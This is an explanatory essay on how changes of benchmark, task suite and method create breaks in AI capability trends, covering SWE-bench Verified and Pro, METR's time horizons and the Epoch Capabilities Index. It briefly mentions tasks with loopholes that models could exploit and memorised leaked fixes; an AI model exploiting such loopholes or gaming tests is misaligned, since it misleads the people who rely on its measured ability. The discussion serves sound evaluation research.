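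The private tasks, which use startups' code, offer a partial check for memorisation. At launch, GPT-5 scored 25.9% on Pro's public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones, a gap of 0.63 logits. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%, a gap of 0.30. In September 2026, Morph listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% and 51.5% on Scale's setup, a gap of 0.41, which is between the two earlier gaps. If newer models had memorised many public tasks, the gap should have widened. Three models are too few to be conclusive, but this is some evidence that leaked fixes were not the main reason for rising scores on that setup.

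### Keep the link, rescore or leave a gap

Keeping the flawed link is the easiest way to continue a series from Verified to Pro, and it avoids a break, but it introduces a bias of unknown size. In the examples above, the wrong ceiling makes the link 0.37 logits too small and contamination makes it 0.44 too large, while the link error between MMLU and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. The two biases might partly cancel, but this can't be assumed. Adding more models to the overlap wouldn't remove them, because all the models are tested on the same faulty tasks and many have probably seen the same leaked fixes.

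*Rescoring* means dropping the broken tasks and recalculating the old models' scores from saved results. This reduces precision only slightly, since cutting Pro from 731 tasks to 512 raises the standard error at a score of 50% from 1.8 to 2.2 points. But the maintainer has to know which tasks to drop, and Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. He wants benchmark scores to come with a second score on any cleaner subset.

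Rescoring a model without the faulty tasks requires its result on each task, not just its overall score. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 Verified tasks. If none of the 400 were among the 82 faulty tasks, its score on the remaining 418 is 96%. If 31 were, its score is 88%, more than a logit lower. A maintainer could audit the tasks independently, but this can take a lot of work. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 flagged tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews. Rescoring also does not remove the effect of leaked fixes on the remaining tasks. On Verified, it would leave many lenient tests in place too, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed.

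If the tools or limits have changed, the maintainer has to rerun the old models. Epoch AI reran key models on Verified in February 2026, when an upgrade to its setup raised scores significantly. Its default chart now shows only results from the upgraded setup, so the scores are comparable, but models that Epoch didn't rerun are missing.

Leaving a gap means ending the Verified series and starting a separate one for Pro. This avoids a false jump and keeps comparisons within each benchmark, but the maintainer can no longer measure how much models improved across the switch. Repeated replacements would leave many short series. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's retraction, which did not name a successor. Fitting many benchmarks jointly could bridge such gaps, though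 faulty tasks would still affect the result.

A maintainer who has only the published scores is safest leaving a gap between the two benchmarks, because linking them could introduce a bias as large as the progress the series is supposed to measure. Someone who has saved each model's results task by task should instead audit the tasks and rescore the models.

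## METR's change of task suite in 2026

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. When METR changed much of its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These shifts occurred even though both suites measure length in human time, which should in principle make their estimates comparable without any link between them.

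### How the 50% time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a person needs, so the horizon describes how difficult the task is rather than how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

To find a task's length, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

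p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness. This is the curve from item response theory, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. The usual method estimates difficulty from the models' own results, but METR takes it from human times.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, such as h × (1/4)^(1/β) for the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies that β is close to 1. At that steepness, the model would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks.

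Horizons have no upper limit, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the horizon doubled every 212 days.

Errors in the human times can affect either the level of this line or its slope. When METR tested models on problems from its own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Using maintainers' times for every task would make all the horizons much shorter, but the doubling time would stay the same if the factor were the same for every task. An error that affects only the shortest or longest tasks does change it. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. This made the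 weaker models' horizons too short, and the doubling time for 2024 was about 70 days instead of 104.

Tasks of the same length also vary widely in how hard they are for models. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's estimated horizon is too long. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single estimate. That reasoning holds if the tasks are too easy by the same amount at every length, but not if the short ones are too hard and the long ones too easy.

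### From 170 tasks to 228

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and ranged in length from a minute to about 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. The other 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password.

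By late 2025, few tasks in the old suite were still too hard for the best models. METR needs such tasks because a model's failures show where its horizon ends. On the old suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. The new suite has 228 tasks, of which 102 are unchanged. Most of the tasks METR removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. If the unchanged tasks include all 66 of the very short ones, only 36 of the 162 longer tasks are the same in both suites. However, some of the revisions changed only the estimate of how long the task takes a human.

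The new suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14. This made the horizon estimates more precise, and the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. It later calculated that 80% of such length estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest of them are more likely to be too high than too low, so the strongest models' horizons are probably somewhat too long.

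### Seven models on both suites

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, or were far behind the best models at release. METR's comparison gives old and new estimates for seven models.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Ratio of new to old |
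|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.52 for the two versions of GPT-4 and 1.23 for the five models from 2025, so no single factor works for both groups. The mean of all seven ratios is 0.96, and a maintainer who looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that the two suites agree and that the series needs no link.

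As with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a constant link would change only the level of the trend, but a ratio that rises with capability also makes it steeper. The best straight line through the logarithms of the seven pairs is

ln(new) = −1.06 + 1.26 × ln(old),

with a standard error of 0.07 on the slope. One doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one, so progress appears 26% faster although the models are the same.

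The two versions of GPT-4 largely determine this result. The five newer models alone give a slope of 1.03, with a standard error of 0.14, so a constant factor of 1.23 fits them well. The table has no model between 8.5 and 56 minutes on the old suite, so the ratio could rise gradually or jump somewhere in that range. The standard errors also treat the seven models as independent, although all attempted the same tasks.

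METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The exception is GPT-4 1106, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. Checking against the old intervals is a weak test, because they allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should be closer together than the intervals suggest. METR makes the same point about its doubling times and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

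GPT-4's estimates may have moved so much partly because of where they are on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but that the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore move its horizon a long way within that range, which includes all four GPT-4 estimates in the table. It also means that going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

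### Separating the software from the tasks

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of this change from the effect of the new tasks, METR ran three models on both suites with both systems. The table shows the models' horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
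|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Vivaria and Inspect give nearly the same results on the new tasks, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old ones. METR also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with both systems. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was longer with Inspect (164 minutes, compared with 122 with Vivaria), and Opus 4.5's was slightly shorter (270 minutes, compared with 289). Neither model's success rate differed significantly between the two systems.

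METR concludes that the software explains only a small share of the changes in its estimates. This is convincing for o3, whose horizon rises by 23% with the new tasks on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. It is less clear for GPT-4o, whose horizon falls from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 when only the software changes and to about 6 when only the tasks change.

GPT-4 0314 provides cleaner evidence. METR ran it on the new tasks with Vivaria before the developer withdrew the model, so the switch to Inspect can't explain its 35% drop. The drop must come from the new tasks or from chance variation between runs.

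### The stitched trend

The new suite has no estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. To extend the series back to 2019, METR combined these models' old horizons with the new ones for later models, without converting either. METR calls this trend "stitched" and labels the old points on its chart.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite (days) | Doubling time, new suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 (stitched) |
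| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The long trend barely changes, but the shorter ones become much steeper. Since 2023, the horizon has grown 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one. The doubling times are 165.3 and 130.8 days, a ratio of 1.26, which is the same as the slope of the line through the seven models. The match is this close partly by luck, because METR used fewer models for the new trend. Still, the new tasks seem to account for most of the apparent speed-up between the two editions. The doubling time is shorter after 2024 on both suites, so whether progress itself accelerated in 2024 is a separate question.

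The stitched trend hides this change because it has a measurement break in early 2023. It uses the old horizon for GPT-3.5 but a new one for the first version of GPT-4, which is 35% shorter than that model's old horizon. At the average pace of the series, that drop equals about four months of progress. Growth after the break is faster, and the two effects roughly cancel when a single line is fitted to all the points. METR notes that the line fits slightly less well than before.

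One way to correct for the change of suite is to multiply the three early horizons by 0.52, the average ratio for the two versions of GPT-4. This would shorten the doubling time from 196.5 days to roughly 183. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 2,475 days later, which is 12.6 doublings at one every 196.5 days. Multiplying GPT-2's horizon by 0.52 adds 0.93 doublings, for a total of 13.5 over the same period.

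This estimate uses only the two ends of the series. In a regression, the effect of moving the three early points depends on the models' release dates but not on their horizons. Using the release dates of the leading models, the corrected doubling time is about 180 days. Neither figure comes from a full refit of METR's data, but both imply that the correction would shorten the doubling time by about two weeks.

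Converting the whole old series with the sloped line above would have a larger effect. It would shorten the old trend's doubling time from 195.8 days to about 155 (195.8/1.26), which is outside METR's 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. It would also cut GPT-3.5's horizon from about 30 seconds to 9. This conversion extrapolates well beyond the overlap, in which the weakest model had a horizon of 5.4 minutes.

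Using no link may be the best choice for the earliest models. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so their horizons depend mainly on the old suite's 66 very short tasks. The new suite also has 66 of these. If they are the same ones, changing the longer tasks should hardly affect GPT-2 or GPT-3, and the true doubling time is probably closer to 196 days than to 183.

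METR could check this without running GPT-2 or GPT-3 again. Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-2 a score of zero on the longer tasks without running it, because the more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on them. METR could assume that both models would also score zero on the new tasks and refit their curves. GPT-3.5 is closer to the one-minute boundary and might need to be run.

### The correction of March 2026

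On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The fit was supposed to choose the h and β that made each model's results most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty that grew with β². This technique, called *regularisation*, is commonly used to prevent extreme estimates, but here it made every curve too shallow.

The effect depended on how capable the model was. A very capable model succeeds on most of the suite, so its curve falls to 50% near the longest tasks, where there are few results. A shallower curve reaches 50% later, which makes the horizon too long. Most of a weak model's results are failures on longer tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% too early. The correction therefore reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

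METR applied the corrected method to every model in the current edition. The result is a *revision*, in which past and recent figures change together, so the series has no date at which the method changes. The revision should still make estimated growth slightly slower, because it mainly lowers the later points. The doubling times in the table above come from January and don't include it.

METR could revise the time-horizon estimate for every model by recalculating from saved results. Changing the tasks required new runs, which were no longer possible for some models. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows the old and new suites as separate editions and records the correction in a log.

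A revision can still create a break in a series that someone else maintains. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.5's horizon in METR's October 2026 data file as about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes. The January figure was 320 minutes. If a researcher had copied the January figure and later added Claude Opus 4.6 at its corrected 719 minutes, the horizon would appear to have grown by a factor of 2.2 between the two models instead of 2.4. To avoid this, the researcher would have to download the whole series again at each update and record which edition it came from.

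### Saturation of the new suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the larger suite as already nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

METR's time-horizon estimates become uncertain near the limit of what its tasks can measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR found that the estimate would fall to about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

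A model's estimated time horizon can fall when the model does better. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original fitted curve was shallow because the model had unexpectedly failed a few easy tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

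METR also tried using the same steepness for all models. This method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other methods METR compared, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours. If METR adopted it and recalculated every model, the series would be revised again without a break. The change would not make up for the shortage of long tasks, since the suite has none longer than 30 hours.

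METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of these required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these show progress, but they can't be converted into minutes without further assumptions.

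Adding open-ended tasks could cause another break even if METR measured their lengths perfectly. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness" from 0 to 16, based on features such as limited resources or a changing environment. On HCAST tasks, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. For a model with β = 1, a drop from 50% to 42% is equivalent to cutting its horizon by just over a quarter. If the average task in a new suite were one point messier, every horizon could fall by about that much with no change in the models.

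Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on more and less messy tasks, so the break might affect only the level of the series. However, their comparison covered models from 2023 and 2024, and training since then has favoured work that a computer can check. To measure the effect on newer models, METR would need to compare the same models' horizons on the January and November suites, including models with horizons well below the January suite's 16-hour limit.

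## The Epoch Capabilities Index: fitting all benchmarks at once

The cases so far joined one benchmark to the next, so an error in a single link affected every later comparison. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses all available scores to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, much as a multilateral price index compares many periods at once. Ho and colleagues developed the method in their *Rosetta Stone* paper, and Epoch AI publishes the index for more than 260 models.

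### Fitting 179 models and 38 benchmarks

The fit uses the S-curve introduced at the start, in which a model with capability C should score σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, the results were similar overall, but more models had implausibly high or low capability estimates.

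The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. This penalty is a form of regularisation, the technique that distorted METR's curves until March 2026. The fit takes a few seconds.

The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, because only the differences C − D matter. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes changes nothing either. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the origin by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and the unit by setting its slope to 1, so one unit of capability is one logit on WinoGrande. This leaves 253 values to estimate: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes. On the resulting scale,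 GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The published index uses a different origin and unit from the paper's scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 index points.

### How a shared model connects two benchmarks

Suppose benchmark A is the reference test, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. An old model has a score only on A, a new model has a score only on B, and a third model has scores on both.

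| Model | Score on A (%) | Score on B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | – |
| Shared | 88 | 27 |
| New | – | 73 |

The scores on A put the old model's capability at 0 and the shared model's at 2. If B also has a slope of 1, the shared model's 27% on B puts it one unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 3. The new model's 73% on B puts it one unit above that, at 4. The new model is 4 units more capable than the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

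Without the shared model, the scores on B imply only that the new model is one unit above B's difficulty. Values of 4 for the new model and 3 for B fit perfectly, but so do 1 and 0, or 11 and 10. The computer would still return an answer, because the penalty favours small values. Among the perfect fits, the penalty is smallest at 0.5 for the new model and −0.5 for B, which would make the new model seem only half a unit better than the old one. The output would not show that this gap came from the penalty instead of the data.

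A single shared model leaves B's slope unknown, as a pairwise link does. The new model's capability would be 3 if the slope were 2, and 6 if it were 0.5.

### What happens when a benchmark is retired

In a joint fit, a retired benchmark's old scores stay in the data. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks in September 2026, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Scores on these old tests still help estimate the capabilities of models from 2023, and newer models don't need scores on them. The series therefore has no date at which it switches from one test to another.

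A benchmark also loses influence gradually as models approach its ceiling, since scores on the flat part of the curve barely affect the estimates.

How long a benchmark stays useful depends on its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, with the first ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, they would cross this range in two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI, so WeirdML leaves much more time to collect overlapping scores.

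Joining the periods still depends on models with informative scores on both older and newer tests. This overlap can be small, as it was in an early edition of the index with models up to September 2025. Epoch AI published that edition's data for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath. No model had scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Five had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, but they scored 82–92% on GSM8K and 1–7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These models would link the two tests poorly because their scores all lie on the flat ends of the two curves. The index has to connect these tests through others of intermediate difficulty, such as GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored 41%.

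Epoch also connects the two versions of FrontierMath indirectly. In 2026 it found errors in 43% of the problems in the original Tiers 1–3 and issued a second version. It treats the two versions as separate benchmarks and divides old scores by the highest attainable score, 57%, so a score of 27% becomes 47%. If a model has scores on both versions, only the new score enters the fit. No model therefore links the two versions directly, and their relative difficulty is estimated entirely from models' results on other benchmarks.

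Sparse overlap can make two versions of the index incomparable. According to a web summary titled *Epoch AI*, this applies to Anthropic's internal version, which adds many private benchmarks.

### Why new benchmarks seem too difficult

Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve.

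A small example shows why this tends to push the estimates up. Suppose a new benchmark has 50 tasks, a slope of 1 and a true difficulty of 4. A model with a known capability of 0 should solve 1.8% of the tasks, or about one. The table shows the difficulty estimated from each possible result.

| Tasks solved | Probability (%) | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 37 | 3.9 |
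| 2 | 17 | 3.2 |
| 3 or more | 6 | 2.8 or less |

A score of zero would imply infinite difficulty, so it is entered as 0.1% in the first row, as Epoch now does. The average estimate is 4.9, almost a full unit too high. Solving two tasks instead of one lowers the estimate by only 0.7, but solving none raises it by 3.

An unknown slope adds to the uncertainty. If the model solves one task, the estimated difficulty is 7.8 with a slope of 0.5, 3.9 with a slope of 1, and 1.9 with a slope of 2. Scores near zero provide little evidence about which slope is right.

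The estimate of the benchmark's difficulty improves once stronger models take the test. A model with a capability of 4 would solve about half of the tasks, and its score would give the difficulty with a standard error of about 0.3. Forecasts made before then will tend to predict too late a date for models to master the benchmark.

The capability estimates for the first models to make progress on a new benchmark may also be too high. A model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty. If the difficulty is estimated at 4.9 when it is really 4, this score alone would put the model's capability at 3.9 instead of 3. The model's results on other tests limit the error, and the difficulty and capability estimates should both fall as more scores arrive.

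### Revisions between editions

Because Epoch fits all the data together, a model's value can change even if its own scores do not. The table compares the early edition with Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026. The early edition listed each reasoning setting separately, while the later one uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings. The table therefore includes only models that had a single setting in the early edition.

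| Model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change | 90% interval, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.7 | −2.0 | 101.7–114.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 | 134.9–139.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 138.0 | 139.7 | +1.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 | 137.4–142.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 | 144.1–147.6 |
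| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 | 145.3–148.5 |

Most of the changes are small compared with the intervals. The exception is Kimi K2, which gained 5.7 points, equal to about five months of progress by the best models. Its early value lies outside the later interval, and it moved from 3 points below DeepSeek-R1 to 1 point above it. The most likely reason is that by 2026 Epoch had more scores for Kimi K2, and from more benchmarks.

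Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 can also change other models' index values. Suppose new data widened the gap between these two by 5% and left the other models where they were on the underlying scale. Epoch would still set the two at 130 and 150, so every other distance on the index would shrink by about 5%. A model at 170 would fall to 168 with no change in its benchmark scores. The models farthest beyond the two fixed points, now the leading ones, would move the most. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says Epoch may revisit the fixed points as it adds models and benchmarks.

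### One number for capability

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues looked for patterns in the prediction errors that would contradict this. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photo was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The paper also cites Greg Burnham of Epoch, who analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension. He named it "Claudiness", and it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

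This matters most for a long series because the kinds of test have changed. The older benchmarks in the index mostly test knowledge, reading and common sense, while many of the newer ones require a model to operate a computer or complete a software project. A 2023 model's index value comes mainly from the older kind of test, and a 2026 model's mainly from the newer kind. The index can compare the two models only if both kinds measure the same underlying capability. As with the chain from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam, a new training method could break this assumption by raising scores on some tests much more than on others. A joint fit would average the resulting disagreement over many benchmarks, which would limit the error from any one of them but not eliminate it.

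Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, each scaled to match the general index. In Epoch's example, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has the mathematics scores expected of a model with 160 overall. Because of this scaling, the indexes can't be used to tell whether AI as a whole is progressing faster in mathematics than in programming.

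### Average scores and double weight

Ho and colleagues fitted the index to each model's average score on each benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, MMLU, with thousands of questions, has no more weight than a benchmark with a few dozen tasks.

It also means that splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight. Suppose one benchmark implies that a model's capability is 2 and another implies 3. If both have equal weight, the estimate is 2.5. Publishing the second benchmark's two halves separately would raise the estimate to about 2.7, even though the model answered the same questions.

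The index includes several pairs of closely related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. A model that is good at one type of task may therefore get credit for it twice. This is less serious than splitting one test in half, because related tests add new questions.

### Uneven test conditions

Epoch ran only five of the paper's benchmarks itself, under consistent conditions. The other scores came from benchmark makers and AI developers, who often used different prompts and tools for different models. As with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, these differences can distort the links between benchmarks.

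Models are also evaluated on different sets of benchmarks. In the early edition, GPT-5 scored 150.0 with medium reasoning effort and 149.6 with high effort. Yet high effort scored better on both benchmarks for which Epoch published results for both settings, with 91% against 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% against 25% on FrontierMath.

Taking the highest score across settings avoids such oddities but biases scores upward. If a model is equally good in three settings and scores around 50% on a test of 100 questions, the highest of three independent scores will be about 4 points too high on average. Newer models tend to have more settings to try, so this bias could slightly exaggerate progress.

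Developers may also publish only flattering results or train their models for particular tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that major developers had reported with ten that they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37), but with so few benchmarks the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

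### Evidence for the scale

As an outside check, Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond scores alone, converted to logits, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but with only about ten models.

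The fitted relationship is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

It gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's estimates. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of capability, or 4 to 5 points on the published index.

This agreement is encouraging because the fit uses no information about release dates or task lengths. But an R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that rose steadily over the same years would be strongly correlated. A harder test would be whether the index predicts differences in time horizon between models released at about the same time. The check is also no longer independent for recent editions, since Epoch has added METR's time horizons to the index.

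The rate of progress was fairly stable in the paper's sensitivity checks. The main estimate for the leading models is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues re-estimated the rate 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the reference benchmark made little difference to the estimated capabilities. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as the S-curve, and both had a typical error of 10 percentage points.

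Adding models from before 2023 changed the result more, lowering the rate to 0.42 units a year. Either progress was slower in those years or the data are too sparse to place the early models correctly. With these models included, GPT-4 is 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 is 1.0 above GPT-4, although many people found the second improvement less impressive. Ho and colleagues consider the estimates for the earliest models especially unreliable.

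None of these checks can show that the benchmarks measure what matters in practice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that many are unrealistic or contain errors. They also say it is unclear what a capability of 3 would mean in absolute terms.

### How Epoch builds the index now

The index grew from 39 benchmarks in the early edition to 41 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and to 59 by September. Epoch now corrects scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer key, as in the MMLU example. It also reviews the benchmarks themselves. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge another four. A poor grade does not necessarily remove a benchmark from the index, since SWE-bench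 Verified, which Epoch labels "Flawed", was on the September list.

In November 2026, Epoch replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which finds a range of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores, instead of a single best set. Epoch publishes the average of each model's plausible capabilities with a 90% interval. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026) says that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The intervals describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty of their own because Epoch fixes their values.

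Two of the changes concern scores near the floor and ceiling. Least squares gives an error of 3 percentage points the same weight at every score. In the new statistical model, errors are assumed to be smaller near 0% and 100%. If the standard deviation on a benchmark is 10 points at a predicted score of 50%, it is only 2.8 points at 2%, so the difference between 2% and 5% affects the fit much more than before. Epoch also now requires each AI model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Under the old rule, any four scores were enough, even if all were close to zero.

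The new method should also estimate the uncertainty in a new benchmark's difficulty more accurately. If every model scores near zero, a wide range of high difficulties will fit the data, so the interval should be wide. Only scores from stronger models can narrow it.

Like METR's correction in March, the new method revised every value at once, so it can create a break only in a series that combines values from different editions. In October, Mantell and Stewart gave Claude Fable 5.1 a 166. On 11 November, a week after Epoch published the new method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The 8-point gap would normally represent about seven months of progress, but some of it may come from the new method.

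## Was the 2024 acceleration real or an effect of changing tests?

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons both began to rise faster in 2024. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. But many new benchmarks also appeared in 2024, a large share of them in mathematics and programming, where reasoning models are strongest. The acceleration could therefore be a real break, a measurement break or both.

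Standard econometric tests can show whether a series contains a break but not what caused it, so settling the dispute also requires checking the benchmarks.

### A break at a known date

Gregory Chow introduced the simplest test in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960). It compares one straight line through all the data with two separate lines, one on each side of a date chosen in advance. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is

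F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k) / (RSS₂ / (n − 2k)),

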